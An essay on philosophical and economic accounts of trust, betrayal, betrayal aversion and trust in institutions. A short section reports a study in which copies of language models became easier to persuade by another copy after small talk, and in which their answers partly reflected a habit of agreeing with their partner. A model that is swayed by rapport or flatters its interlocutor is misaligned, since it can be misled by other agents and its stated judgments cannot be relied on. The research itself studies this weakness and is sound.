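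Suppose you ask a friend to water your plants "around three times" while you are away. You mean three times a week, but she thinks you mean three times a day, and the plants die. To decide whether to trust her with your plants again, you need to know how likely she is to make another mistake. If she misread your message, the dead plants show very little about how she regards your friendship. But if she drowned them on the first day to save herself the other visits, you may be hurt, and the critics say that your hurt is a response to the damage to the friendship, not to your belief turning out to be false.

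This explains why you might feel betrayed if your husband had an affair but not if he cancelled lunch. It also explains the cold marriage, where there is no trust but still a relationship to damage. But it is hard to describe damage to a friendship without mentioning trust. If you find out you can't count on your friend, you have lost much of what made her a friend. The proposal also needs to specify that people follow the norms because they accept them. Otherwise, the customers in Baier's poisoned shop would count as trusting each other once the guards arrived.

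### Hinchman on the deeper failure

Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, agrees that betrayal depends on more than whether someone did what you relied on them to do, but he still treats it as a betrayal of trust. He calls trust "disappointed" when the trusted party doesn't do what the truster relied on them to do, whatever the reason. (Philosophers of trust usually use the word more narrowly, for cases where the truster has no complaint.) Trust is betrayed when the trusted party doesn't respond to the truster's needs as they both understood she would. He argues that either can happen without the other.

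In Hinchman's example of betrayal without disappointment, two people are hiking. One finds a leaf he likes and, because his pack is full, asks his companion to carry it in hers. She thinks he is an idiot and takes the leaf to shut him up, putting it where it will probably be safe. Hinchman is inclined to say that she has betrayed her companion's trust, even if the leaf survives and he never learns what she was thinking. If she had shown her contempt openly, he could still have relied on her to keep the leaf safe, but it would have been irrational to trust her with it.

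I find it more natural to call the companion rude than to say she betrayed anyone. But the employer who daydreamed about the women in his office is a more serious case of the same kind.

Hinchman gives an example of disappointment without betrayal. A man on a hiring committee promises each of two colleagues, one of whom is his wife, that he will read the remaining applications that day. The couple's child then falls ill, and the man has to stay at home with him, so the applications go unread. Hinchman thinks that the man owes the other colleague an apology but not his wife. She was relying on him because of her own plans, which she would have to drop if he didn't look after the child. By breaking the promise, he did what she needed. Hinchman says that the obligation to her lapsed, while the obligation to the colleague remained but was less important than looking after the child.

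Hinchman reverses the case to rule out the possibility that the man owes his wife no apology only because couples are more forgiving. If he is minding the colleague's child and the child suddenly needs urgent care, he should apologise to his wife for the unread applications, not to the colleague.

In Hinchman's view, the shared understanding that trust depends on usually begins when one person invites another to trust them. He describes a lost hiker who sees a wilderness guide through his binoculars. The guide despises him and would never help him, but he reads her lips as she mutters that the campsite is to the north. He can rely on what she says because he knows she is good at her job. If she told him this directly, he would have the same information, but she would also have taken on an obligation to him. If she turned out to be wrong, he could hold it against her only if she had told him.

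The difficult cases for Hinchman are failures by people who mean well. He says that if the companion packs the leaf too tightly because she doesn't realise how fragile it is, it is hard to see how she has betrayed the man who gave it to her. He later says that if she fails to keep it safe, she betrays the man's trust even if she did her best. Both claims can be true only if you can betray someone's trust without betraying them. We could use the words that way, but "betraying someone's trust" would then seem to mean only letting them down.

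### Trusting the ground

All these philosophers assume that we can trust only people, or things that act like people. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that we can also trust ropes, ladders, online calendars and the ground, in a sense that goes beyond relying on them. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without asking whether it will fail.

If you cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, you look at the ground and test it before each step. You rely on the ground because you have nowhere else to stand, but you don't trust it. On an ordinary pavement, you walk without thinking about the ground. Nguyen says that if the ground gives way in the muddy field, you are glumly disappointed, but if it gives way on the pavement, you are shocked and feel betrayed. He quotes descriptions of earthquakes that left people unable to trust the ground, and a sociological study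 of war that describes the same loss in soldiers. These people still have to rely on the ground, so the trust they lost must be different from reliance.

This attitude is a general disposition, so you can occasionally question something and still trust it. People can't check everything they depend on, and Nguyen thinks we cope by letting some things into our thinking and acting, almost as if they were parts of us. We feel betrayed by a rope that fails in roughly the way we feel betrayed by shaky hands or a failing memory.

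The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has suggested that when a device fails us, we hold its designers to account. Nguyen replies that the ground can fail us too, and nobody designed it. A rope does have a manufacturer, but a climber who wonders whether to trust her rope may have no doubts about the manufacturer. She wants to know whether the rope is still sound after years of use.

Most philosophers of trust would probably say that this is a different kind of trust. Nguyen agrees, and he doesn't claim that we can blame a rope. The two accounts differ about Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by him without a second thought. On Nguyen's account, they may well have trusted him, and been shocked when he slept in. On Baier's, they only relied on him, because he owed them nothing. The shock of falling through a rotten floor is also unlike what you feel about the friend at your door, except that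 both are sudden and unpleasant, since a floor has no reasons for giving way that you could ask about.

Nguyen's account describes part of what happened in the poisoned shop, where the customers started to think about poison when they bought food. Suppose they stop thinking about it after a year with good guards. On Nguyen's account they have recovered their trust, but Baier could say they have just got used to relying on the guards.

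### More than one kind of trust

If both descriptions of the customers are correct, "trust" names more than one attitude, as pluralists about trust hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that existing accounts disagree about how trust relates to reliance, optimism, belief, obligation, monitoring and assurance, among other things. Every account in the table above also has a counterexample. Pluralists can explain this by saying that the accounts describe different attitudes, so an example of one attitude can be a counterexample to an account of another.

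Pluralism may make theories of trust too easy to defend. Hawley could say that the lovers with no strings attached have another kind of trust, and Hardin could say the same about the women in the office. So a pluralist needs evidence for a second kind of trust besides the counterexample it is supposed to explain.

I think there is some support for Nguyen's distinction. A single relationship can involve both kinds of trust or only one. You might stop questioning your doctor's advice because you think she cares about you, but you might also trust a friend to drive your children home and still look at the clock every five minutes. We also restore the two kinds in different ways. If a friend has let you down, a sincere apology may help you trust her again. To trust a rope again after a bad slip, you inspect it, and to trust the ground again after an earthquake, you may have to wait until you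 stop thinking about it. Carter's distinction between ordinary and therapeutic trust has similar support, because the two aim at different things and can fail in different ways. It is less clear that relying on someone's goodwill and relying on their commitment are two kinds of trust rather than two reasons for the same kind.

Nguyen thinks these attitudes share the name "trust" because they all extend our agency by bringing in parts of the outside world. That may be too broad, since picking up a hammer also extends what you can do, even if you first check that the head isn't loose.

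### What remains of the betrayal test

The betrayal test works best for the kind of trust we have in people, and it needs Baier's wider wording. When you rely on someone for something, the test is whether they could fail you in it in a way that would betray you or at least let you down. If they couldn't, you are only relying on them. The defender could let his goalkeeper down, and the son could let his parents down, even if they would overlook a scratch on the door. Kant's neighbours only relied on him, because he couldn't let them down by staying in bed.

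A positive answer doesn't show that you trust the person. The wife had stopped trusting her husband long before he betrayed her. The drama student who counts only on her classmates' fear of failing the course doesn't trust them either, though they would wrong her by letting her fall. The test can show whether someone is in a position to let you down, but whether you trust them also depends on your own attitude.

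Andrea is still a difficult case. She trusted Ben to stay her friend. If he had dropped her without a word, she could have complained, so her trust seems to pass the test. But her complaint would have been about how he ended the friendship. If he could not have wronged her just by ending it, then either she was only relying on him or some trust in people fails even this version of the test.

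## How accepting possible betrayal differs from taking a risk

People can knowingly risk betrayal without trusting anyone. Suppose a detective pays an informer for an address. She thinks it quite likely that he will pocket the money and warn the man she is looking for, but the address is worth the price to her. She is gambling on him and has accepted a good chance that he will betray her, but it would be odd to say that she trusts him.

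She also hedges against the risk by having an officer follow the informer if she can spare one. People who trust someone often don't take such precautions, and they may think it would be wrong to.

### Checking up on people

Keren's *Trust and Belief* describes a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a lot of money in the till while she runs an errand. Before leaving, she switches on a security camera to watch him. She may well believe he is honest and be using the camera just in case. Keren says the owner still doesn't really trust him not to steal. One reason to agree is that she is now relying partly on his fear of being caught, like the customers in Baier's poisoned shop once the guards arrived.

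Checking can also change how the other person behaves. Keren thinks people are trustworthy partly because they respond to others' dependence on them. If you keep checking your grounds for trusting a friend, she may notice your lack of trust and become less willing to respond to your dependence on her. You can foresee this, so your trust may not recover even if everything you find is in her favour.

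But a camera doesn't always show distrust, because for Keren what matters is the truster's reason for acting or not acting. If the owner only wants a film for training new staff, the employee can't complain that she doesn't trust him. Parents who ring the babysitter to thank her aren't checking up on her either. And an owner who is so nervous about a new employee that she forgets to switch on the camera isn't trusting him, even though he isn't being filmed.

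This allows for a lot of checking. The owner may count the till every evening because the employee is bad at arithmetic, and still trust him not to steal. Trust is harder to reconcile with checking for the failure you trust someone to avoid. Suppose that before jumping, a skydiver inspects the parachute her friend packed. She would be astonished to find a fault, but a mistake would kill her. Keren accepts that confident people can take every precaution when the stakes are high, and concludes that confidence isn't enough for trust. The skydiver might reply that she does trust her friend, and that she inspects every parachute no matter who packed it.

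Keren can partly agree with her, because he thinks trust comes in degrees. How much you trust someone depends partly on how strong a reason you see against taking precautions and how far you act on that reason. A skydiver who checks her parachute once trusts the friend who folded it more than a skydiver who stands behind him while he folds it. Precautions also differ in how much they interfere with the trusted person. The parents in Carter's example insured their car before lending it to their teenager, which reduced what they could lose but left him as free as before. That may be why insurance is less insulting than a tracking device.

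### Reasons for trusting and reasons for taking the chance

The detective's good reason for relying on the informer was the value of the address. Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that reasons of this kind are never reasons for trusting a particular person to do a particular thing. The same goes for nobler reasons, such as wanting to build a friendship or not wanting to hurt someone's feelings. They may show that trust would be useful or admirable without showing that the other person is trustworthy. You trust someone less the more you need such reasons to get yourself to rely on her.

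In one of Hieronymi's examples, you arrange to meet someone for dinner and plan an event. Later you hear that all her friends will be at her favourite restaurant that evening to celebrate a promotion. You doubt that she will turn up, but you go anyway. She does come, and you tell her about your doubts and how you overcame them. Hieronymi thinks she would be more bothered by your doubts than impressed by your decision. Hieronymi calls what you did "entrusting". You let your evening depend on someone without being confident in her, which is more trusting than staying at home but less than full trust.

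The difference is clearer when trusting someone only requires believing them. Suppose colleagues accuse your friend of a serious mistake at work, and she tells you she didn't make it. For the sake of the friendship, you could act as if she were innocent. But she wants you to believe her, and you can't believe something because it would be good for a friendship. In Holton's drama class, by contrast, you can let yourself fall just because you want to build trust in the group, since falling is an action and you can do it for any reason that seems good enough.

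Holton thought that you could come to believe your friend by deciding to trust her. Hieronymi replies that you would then know your belief came from something unconnected with the truth, so you couldn't rationally keep it.

If trust requires belief, that belief has to rest on something other than the person's record of being right, or trust would be a kind of forecast. Hieronymi points out that if you believe your friend only because her statements usually turn out to be true, you are treating her "like a good thermometer", and a thermometer can't betray you.

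Her tentative suggestion starts from how we know our own plans. If you intend to go to a lecture tomorrow, you think about your reasons for going, perhaps that the speaker is a friend, and take it for granted that you will act on them. You don't work out whether you will be there by counting how often you have kept such intentions. You can think about another person in a similar way, by assuming that they are competent and mean well and considering their reasons, especially the fact that you are relying on them.

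This is an attractive description of trusting a friend, but it may also fit the confidence trickster, who counts on his victim to see a reason to help him. Hieronymi would say that the trickster treats his victim's intentions as facts to exploit, not as decisions that are up to the victim. That is probably right, but she admits that her suggestion is sketchy, and it depends mostly on the difference between these two ways of thinking about someone's reasons.

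In everyday speech, we often measure trust by how much people put at risk. If a man leaves his life savings with a nephew he considers unreliable, we may say he trusted his nephew with everything. Hieronymi prefers a stricter sense of the word, which she calls the purist's. In that sense, the man trusted his nephew very little. She can then say that people sometimes risk betrayal without trusting, as the detective did, and that a politician can betray people who never trusted him.

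Hieronymi also points out that people try to protect themselves from betrayal by telling themselves beforehand that the other person will probably let them down. She thinks this usually fails, because a wish to avoid pain is no evidence that someone is unreliable. The habit suggests that confidence affects how betrayed people feel, but it doesn't show that confidence affects how badly they have been wronged.

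### Setting evidence aside

Keren agrees with Hieronymi that you can't trust someone unless you believe she is trustworthy. But people who share that belief can act very differently, as the shop owner shows, so he adds a second requirement. He bases it on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of "preemptive" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an officer's order to stay at his post gives a soldier a reason to disregard the cold rather than weigh it against the order. Keren thinks that when we trust someone, her trustworthiness gives us a similar reason not to take precautions against her failing us.

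Weighing the evidence for yourself is one of these precautions. Keren compares two women who tell you the same thing. Sandy asks you to take her word for it, while Evelyn gives you very good evidence. In both cases, you believe the claim without considering anything else you know. Evelyn can fairly say that you were right but should have looked at the rest of the evidence, whereas Sandy can't say this without taking back her request that you take her word for it.

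Keren's other example involves two doctors who each examine a patient, form an opinion, and then compare notes. Each relies on the other, and if they agree, both have more reason to be confident. If instead each bases her diagnosis entirely on the other's word, neither can go on believing it on that basis once they find this out. Keren concludes that two people can knowingly rely on each other about the same question but can't knowingly trust each other about it, because trusting someone's word means leaving your own evidence out. A critic could reply that the example already assumes this view of trust. A doctor might say that she trusts her colleague's diagnosis and also has a view of her own, and Keren has to count that as less than full trust.

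To trust someone, you need a reason to drop precautions that comes from what you believe about that person. Keren imagines a captain who orders his sergeant to act as if he trusts Private Smith. The sergeant obeys and takes no precautions, but his reason is the order, and he may not trust Smith at all.

Keren thinks this explains why trust resists evidence without being blind in the way that fear is. A mother who is out for the evening and hears something that raises doubts about the babysitter may give her trust in the babysitter as a reason to ignore it. A man who is afraid of a harmless dog also ignores evidence, but if you remind him of all the times it hasn't bitten him, he won't give his fear as a reason to ignore them.

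The mother's reasoning is risky because it would keep her in her seat even if Sarah were neglecting the child. Nobody should reason this way about a scream. On Keren's account, the mother's reason for ignoring evidence can be stronger or weaker, so a scream can outweigh it even though a faint cry doesn't. He disagrees with Hieronymi, who doubts that trust rests on ordinary evidence. Keren thinks that a belief in Sarah's trustworthiness can rest on evidence like any other belief, and that it then gives the mother a reason to stop looking for more.

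### The trust game

Philosophers have mostly argued about this difference from examples, while economists have tried to measure whether people treat trusting as a gamble. Their experiments usually use a version of the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995.

The truster starts with some money and can send any part of it to another player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the other player decides how much to give back. Suppose the truster sends $10 and the experimenter triples it. If the other player returns $15, both gain. But she could keep all $30, and if both players care only about money, she would keep whatever she received, so he would send nothing.

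The amount a player sends in a trust game is a poor measure of trust, because people can send money for other reasons. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues) notes that some players send money even when the rules forbid the other player to return any, so they must be giving it away. A player may also send a lot because he enjoys taking risks, whether another player or chance decides the outcome.

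In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) designed an experiment to separate reluctance to risk betrayal from reluctance to take risks in general. The truster could take $10 for certain or choose a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. They asked him for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which he would prefer the gamble.

If he cares only about his average winnings, that probability is the p that solves 15p + 8(1 − p) = 10. This gives 7p = 2, so p is 2/7, or about 0.29. A higher answer means he wants better odds than the money alone justifies.

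The rules gave people a reason to answer honestly. The experimenters already had a true probability, or worked one out from the other players' choices. If it was at least as high as the figure the truster named, he played the gamble at that probability. Otherwise he received $10. A truster who named too high a figure could miss a gamble he wanted, and one who named too low a figure could end up in a gamble he didn't want.

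The experiment had three versions, each with different participants. In the trust game, the gamble depended on another player, who could choose $15 for each of them or take $22 and leave the truster with $8. In the "decision problem", chance settled the gamble and nobody else was involved. In the "risky dictator game", chance also settled the gamble, but there was a second player with the same possible winnings as in the trust game. This version is needed because the truster's choice affects the second player, who gets $15 or $22 if he gambles and $10 if he doesn't. A generous truster might gamble for her sake, and an envious one might refuse because he could end up with $8 to her $22.

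| Version | What settles the gamble | Second player with money at stake | Mean lowest acceptable probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | Chance | No | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky dictator game | Chance | Yes | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | The second player | Yes | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The two versions with chance didn't differ significantly, so generosity and envy seem to have made little difference overall. But participants wanted much better odds when another person decided the outcome. The gamble is worth $10.24 on average at a probability of 0.32 and $11.78 at 0.54, so they wanted about $1.50 more to give up a certain $10. Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain this difference by the harm of being betrayed, beyond the lost money. Economists call the reluctance to risk this harm "betrayal aversion".

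A later paper, *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008), expresses the explanation as a formula. The good outcome has a value of 1, the certain $10 has a value of s, and the bad outcome has a value of 0 when it comes by chance. When chance decides, the lowest acceptable probability of the good outcome is therefore s. When a person decides, the bad outcome has a value of −b, where b is the extra loss from being betrayed, and the lowest acceptable probability rises to (s + b)/(1 + b).

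With the averages of 0.32 and 0.54, b is about 0.48, nearly half the difference in value between $15 and $8. Very roughly, it is as if getting $8 because of someone's choice felt like getting less than $5 by chance. This calculation treats two groups of people as one average person, so it gives only an idea of the size of the effect.

### Other explanations of the gap

The 2004 experiment was small, with 31 trusters in the trust game and 29 in the risky dictator game, all of them students. The 2008 study added 688 people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Together with the earlier American results, it showed that people in all six countries wanted better odds when relying on a person in the trust game than they did in the risky dictator game. The average gap was 0.15, and it was almost the same for men and women. It was largest in Oman, at 0.25, followed by the United States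 at 0.22, Turkey at 0.16 and Switzerland at 0.11. The gaps in China (0.09) and Brazil (0.08) were not statistically significant.

Even a reliable gap could have causes other than a dislike of betrayal, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser list several. People may dislike handing control to someone else, or having to judge a stranger's character and perhaps getting it wrong. They may not want to put the other player in an awkward position, or to owe their winnings to her kindness. Each of these would also raise the odds they ask for, and their answers don't show which outcome had changed in value.

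Bohnet and Zeckhauser defend their explanation with other experiments, in which employers paid to punish workers who had taken a high wage and then shirked. A dislike of losing control doesn't explain why anyone would pay to do that. But the employers were reacting to shirking that had already happened, so their behaviour shows that people mind such treatment without showing whether the prospect of it made the students cautious.

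Uncertainty might also explain the gap, because it is easier to picture drawing a marble from an urn than to guess what a stranger will do. Bohnet and colleagues answer that this shouldn't matter, because they asked what odds people would accept, not what odds they expected. This is correct for someone who fully understands the question. But in the American trust game, people who said they would trust only women asked for an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.49 for everyone else. They may have been more averse to betrayal, or they may have expected less of a randomly chosen partner and let this affect their answer, which the method was supposed to prevent.

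The experimenters tested everyone's understanding before the game and corrected the few who got it wrong. But naming a minimum probability is an unusual task, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser accept that people might behave differently if they simply had to choose between the $10 and the gamble.

### Whether the players trust each other

Bohnet told Harvard Magazine, in *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, that trust is "about the willingness to be betrayed" and not only about the willingness to take risks. This differs from Baier's similar-sounding idea of accepted vulnerability, which is vulnerability to ill will that the truster doesn't expect. Someone who accepts the gamble at a probability of 0.54 accepts a 46 per cent chance that the other player will take the larger share. In the American game, only 9 of the 31 second players were willing to split the money evenly, so anyone who played faced a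 71 per cent chance of getting the smaller share. A person who goes ahead with such odds in mind is much more like the detective than like someone who trusts a friend.

The second player's choice to take $22 is also a doubtful example of betrayal. The players are strangers who never speak, and the instructions call her options 1 and 2. She has made no promise, so on Hawley's account it is hard to say what commitment she breaks, and on Cogley's account the two players have no relationship to rupture. The view Jones adopted in 2012 fits the idea of betrayal better, since the second player knows that someone's winnings depend on her. But many people would say she was greedy, or that she took advantage of the first player, and keep "betrayed" for worse things.

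The experiments suggest that people's attitudes to money and chance aren't enough to predict whether they will rely on a stranger. Philosophers who treat trust as an estimate of risk can accept this. They can count betrayal as one of the truster's possible losses, as the formula does with b, and still say that he is gambling.

To find out whether trusting is a different attitude from taking a risk, experimenters would have to look at more than the odds people accept. If Keren is right, people who trust their partner should sometimes turn down a free chance to check her record, although a gambler never would. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion* reports a related experiment on what happens when people can avoid the painful knowledge that they were betrayed. But not wanting to learn of a betrayal afterwards is different from seeing no need to check beforehand, and the detective might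 not want to learn of one either.

Reluctance to risk betrayal affects how people treat each other. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) reports experiments in which groups that included betrayal-averse people achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them. A likely reason is that trusted players are less willing to betray when some of the people depending on them would mind it.

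The same reluctance might also do harm. In a conference talk, Goldberg (2026) noted that people react much more strongly to bad motives than to incompetence. He suggested that we may listen mainly to people who share our values to avoid feeling betrayed by those who don't. This is a conjecture, but such a harm would not show up in the laboratory games, where nobody can choose a partner.

### Safety products as traitors

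Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff used the term "betrayal aversion" in a 2003 paper about protectors that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. They asked people about crimes and unsafe products. Bohnet and colleagues report that respondents felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and wanted to punish the betrayals more.

People even seem to avoid products that might betray them. Suppose that with one air bag you have a 2 per cent chance of dying in a serious crash. With another, you have a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the air bag itself. The second is nearly twice as safe, but Gershoff and Koehler explain in *Safety First?* (2011) that people tend to accept less protection overall to eliminate a very small chance that the product will harm them. HealthDay's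 *Emotions May Sidetrack Use of Safety Devices* (2011) describes a choice of this kind from their study, between two cars with different air bags.

An air bag can't betray anyone, so if people react to it as they would to a traitor, feeling betrayed is weak evidence that someone has betrayed them, or that they trusted anyone in the philosophers' sense. The reaction fits better with Nguyen's view, since he thinks people can feel betrayed by the ground.

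There are also simpler explanations, which don't require the buyer to think of an air bag as disloyal. She may be thinking of the manufacturer, who sold her the air bag as protection and can be at fault. Or she may find it worse to die from something she chose to install than from a crash she couldn't avoid, just as parents may fear a vaccine's side effects more than the disease.

Scholars disagree about whether the reaction is sensible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often make moral judgments by rules of thumb. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accepted this in general but disagreed with him about cases that involve a risk of betrayal. Their position is easy to defend when a person is to blame, because a society that punished corrupt bodyguards no more than clumsy ones would soon have more corrupt bodyguards. It is harder to defend for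 the air bag, because choosing the more dangerous car deters nobody unless manufacturers notice and improve the product.

### Machines that seem to choose

An AI system is an object that can look as if it makes choices, and Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam argue that this appearance affects trust in two ways. People's trust in a system that seems to have little agency depends mostly on what they think of its designer, but if the system seems to think and plan for itself, they direct their trust at the system and expect to feel more betrayed if it fails them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises this model.

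On this model, giving an assistant a name, a gender and a voice, as designers often do to increase trust, could make people less willing to use it. Suppose a user would take a gamble that depends on pure luck only if it had at least a 32 per cent chance of success, and a plain booking tool has a betrayal cost of 0.1. By the formula from the trust game, she will use the tool if she thinks it has at least a 38 per cent chance of getting her booking right. The designers then add a friendly voice, which raises her estimate of that chance from 40 to 45 per cent but also raises the betrayal cost to 0.3. She now needs a 48 per cent chance, so she stops using the tool even though she thinks it has improved.

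These numbers are invented, and Vanneste and Puranam offer a theory, not an experiment. Repeating Bohnet and Zeckhauser's design with a machine as the second player would be the obvious test, but the results would be hard to interpret. A person who takes $22 gains at the truster's expense, while a machine has no use for money. If the $22 goes to the company that built the machine, people may be reacting to the company. If it goes to nobody, then nobody gains from the betrayal, and the game is much like the version with the urn.

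### Language models as trusters

Buyl and colleagues also studied AI systems as trusters. Using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer language models have since replaced, they had two copies of the same model talk to each other and measured how far one trusted the other. They wanted to know whether tests designed for people give consistent results when a model takes them, and they don't claim that models trust in the psychological sense.

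The researchers tried to build trust by having the copies make three rounds of small talk, or by giving the truster either a ready-made friendly conversation or standing instructions that described the other copy as, for instance, a long-time collaborator. They then tested the truster with an 18-item psychological questionnaire about dependability, faith and predictability, and with investment games using imaginary budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. They also tested whether the other copy could talk the truster out of its usual answer to a contentious question or a comparison of two politicians.

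The results varied by measure and by model. After small talk, GPT-4o gave much higher scores for faith in its partner, while DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed. Attempts to build trust had little effect on GPT-4o's investments, and they made DeepSeek-V3 invest less when the budget was large. Yet every attempt made the models easier to persuade. The persuasive message was the same each time, so better arguments can't explain this. On the contentious questions, small talk alone raised the rate of persuasion by roughly 16 to 18 percentage points, averaged over the three models.

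Buyl and colleagues then compared 24 variants of these methods to see whether those that worked well on one test also worked well on the others. The two persuasion tests agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean they ranked the variants identically). But the methods that most increased stated faith tended to do worst in the investment games with $1,000 (a correlation of −0.54). These figures describe averages over three models, and they don't show that a model which reports more trust in a particular conversation will invest less in that conversation. Still, they make it unwise to judge how easily a model could be misled by another by asking it whether it trusts its partner.

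It is less clear which of the tests, if any, measures trust. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers partly reflect the models' habit of agreeing with whoever they are talking to. No real money is at risk in the investment games, so a model that invests $100,000 accepts no vulnerability. Persuasion comes closest to what Keren describes, because a truster who takes someone's word gives less weight to other evidence. But Keren's truster does this because she believes the speaker is trustworthy. Three rounds of small talk provide little evidence of that, so we would call a person who changed her mind after them gullible.

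## Trust in institutions and professions

People say they trust or distrust banks, hospitals, governments and the medical profession as readily as they say it of their friends. Philosophers disagree about what this means, and two failures at a bank show why.

In one case, your bank's servers crash overnight and your mortgage payment bounces. You have to explain yourself to the lender and pay a late fee. In another, the servers work, but the bank's managers learn that a savings bond the bank holds will probably lose most of its value. They tell branch staff to recommend it to customers about to retire. You buy it on the bank's advice and lose a third of your savings.

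The crash gives you a reason to move your account, but it would be strange to feel betrayed by it. If you had bought the bond, you might well say that the bank had betrayed you, even if you had no particular banker in mind.

### Which accounts of betrayal fit the two failures

The bank had agreed to make your payments, so the crash is different from Kant sleeping in. Hawley's commitment account explains why you can complain about it. The account also explains your complaint about the bond, since a bank that gives advice commits itself to giving it honestly. But it treats the crash and the dishonest advice as the same kind of failure, as it did with the friend who set her alarm wrongly and the friend who stood outside your door.

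The view Jones adopted in 2012 separates them better. A bank can take its customers' dependence seriously and still be bad at running computers. The managers who sold the bond knew that customers depended on the bank's advice, and used that dependence to get rid of a bad investment. Stout's account of betrayal as disloyalty also fits the bond sale, if the managers put the bank's shareholders ahead of the customers they were supposed to help. On Cogley's account, only customers whose relationship with the bank entitles them to its goodwill could feel betrayed, and someone who has only used the cash machine may not have such a relationship.

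The crash would be more like the bond case if engineers had warned for years that the servers were failing, and the managers had decided that late fees were the customers' problem. Your payment would bounce for the same technical reason, but your complaint would be much more serious.

### Whether the bank betrayed you or its managers did

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley argues that we lose little if we ask only whether groups are reliable and keep our resentment for people, such as the managers who betrayed us. She doesn't claim to have proved that groups can't be trustworthy. She compares an organisation's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. If the reading is wrong, we can blame the people who designed, operate or maintain the machine, but nobody thinks the machine lied.

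You can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door without knowing who it was, though you wouldn't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. In the same way, a customer can be furious with the managers about the bond without knowing who they were.

Hawley also explains why the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability matters more for individuals than for institutions. People have no general duty to be reliable in every way that would suit us, so we need a word for the ways in which they do have a duty to be reliable. Hawley can't require you to read everything she has published, for example. But we can require public institutions to be reliable in the ways that matter to us. This seems right about hospitals and courts, but it makes them unlike clocks. If we can require a hospital to be reliable, we have grounds for complaint when it isn't, and Hawley has to say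 that the complaint is really against the people responsible for it.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks Hawley may be right about resentment but is wrong about trust. His example is the anger at BP after its negligence caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers. He gives two reasons to doubt that this anger was resentment in Strawson's sense. Some philosophers hold that when we blame someone, we want them to feel the pain they caused, and a company can't feel anything. BP's failings also probably weren't personal.

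For Bennett, trusting a group means being confident that its commitments will motivate it, and doesn't depend on such reactions. Groups make commitments when they sign contracts, for example, and they can respond to reasons, as a trade union does when its members argue about strategy. People can also rely on a group without trusting it. A corrupt politician may rely on his country's courts being too weak to convict him. During the Covid pandemic, someone who disapproved of the drug industry could rely on its desire for profit to produce a vaccine quickly.

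Bennett also rejects the comparison with a machine. If you suspect that a local factory is polluting the river, you can test the water yourself or take the company's word that it isn't. The company, unlike the water, can choose words that mislead you. Hawley could answer that some employee chose the words. But Bennett points out that your confidence in an institution can survive a complete change of staff, and that you can think well of everyone in a ministry and still expect its bureaucracy to defeat them. Judgments about a group can therefore differ from judgments about its members, though the same is true of a machine, which can be worse than its parts.

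Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, think surveys count against Hawley. In 2008, during the financial crisis, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked 1,034 American households how much they trusted various people and institutions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Banks scored 2.95 on average and bankers 2.60. If trusting a bank were just trusting its bankers, the two scores should be about the same. But Hawley can explain the gap by saying that people were only relying on the banks. Government insurance, for instance, protected most depositors' savings however greedy the bankers were.

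Pouryousefi and Tallant reply that people were angry with the banks, which suggests they had done more than rely on them. When Roger Bennett and Rita Kottasz asked 1,066 people about the part British banks had played in the crisis, their anger averaged 3.67 out of 5. This shows that people treat banks as able to wrong them, but people could be mistaken about that. Pouryousefi and Tallant themselves discuss a child who trusts a blackboard because a trickster makes it seem to talk, and feels betrayed when it misleads her.

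The most difficult case for Hawley is one in which nobody knew enough to be guilty. Suppose the bank's analysts know that the bond is bad but think only professional investors are buying it, while the sales managers know that pensioners are buying it but think the bond is safe. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England's failure to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, an American appeals court accepted that the jury could add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. On that approach, the bank in the example knew it was selling pensioners a bad bond.

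This holds companies responsible for what they do, but it doesn't show that a bank has a mind. Hawley could say that somebody was responsible for letting the two departments work without communicating. But that person was careless and didn't knowingly sell anyone a bad bond. If only people can betray us, then the pensioners were badly let down but not betrayed, which may be the right conclusion.

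### What citizens can know about a government

Hardin doubted, for a different reason, that citizens can trust even a government that deserves it. On his theory, trust requires that the other person count your interests among their own. You can learn over the years that a garage owner does this, but hardly any citizen knows enough about the officials who run a country to tell whether they do, and most of those officials have never heard of her. Hardin thought that citizens could at best have confidence in a government, meaning that they expect it to keep performing as it has. He didn't think this was much of a loss, because governments can work well without their citizens' trust, and liberal constitutions rest on the assumption that people in power need watching.

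Hardin's conclusion depends on how much he thinks people must know about a government to trust it. As Pouryousefi and Tallant explain, Faulkner holds that citizens can trust a government in a general way, by holding it to doing the right thing and being optimistic that it will. Bennett makes a similar point about the American National Election Study, whose index of trust in government goes back to 1958. One question behind the index, about wasted taxes, concerns competence. Another is whether the government is run for everyone's benefit or by "a few big interests looking out for themselves". People can have a view about that without knowing any officials, though Hardin could fairly ask what evidence they have for it.

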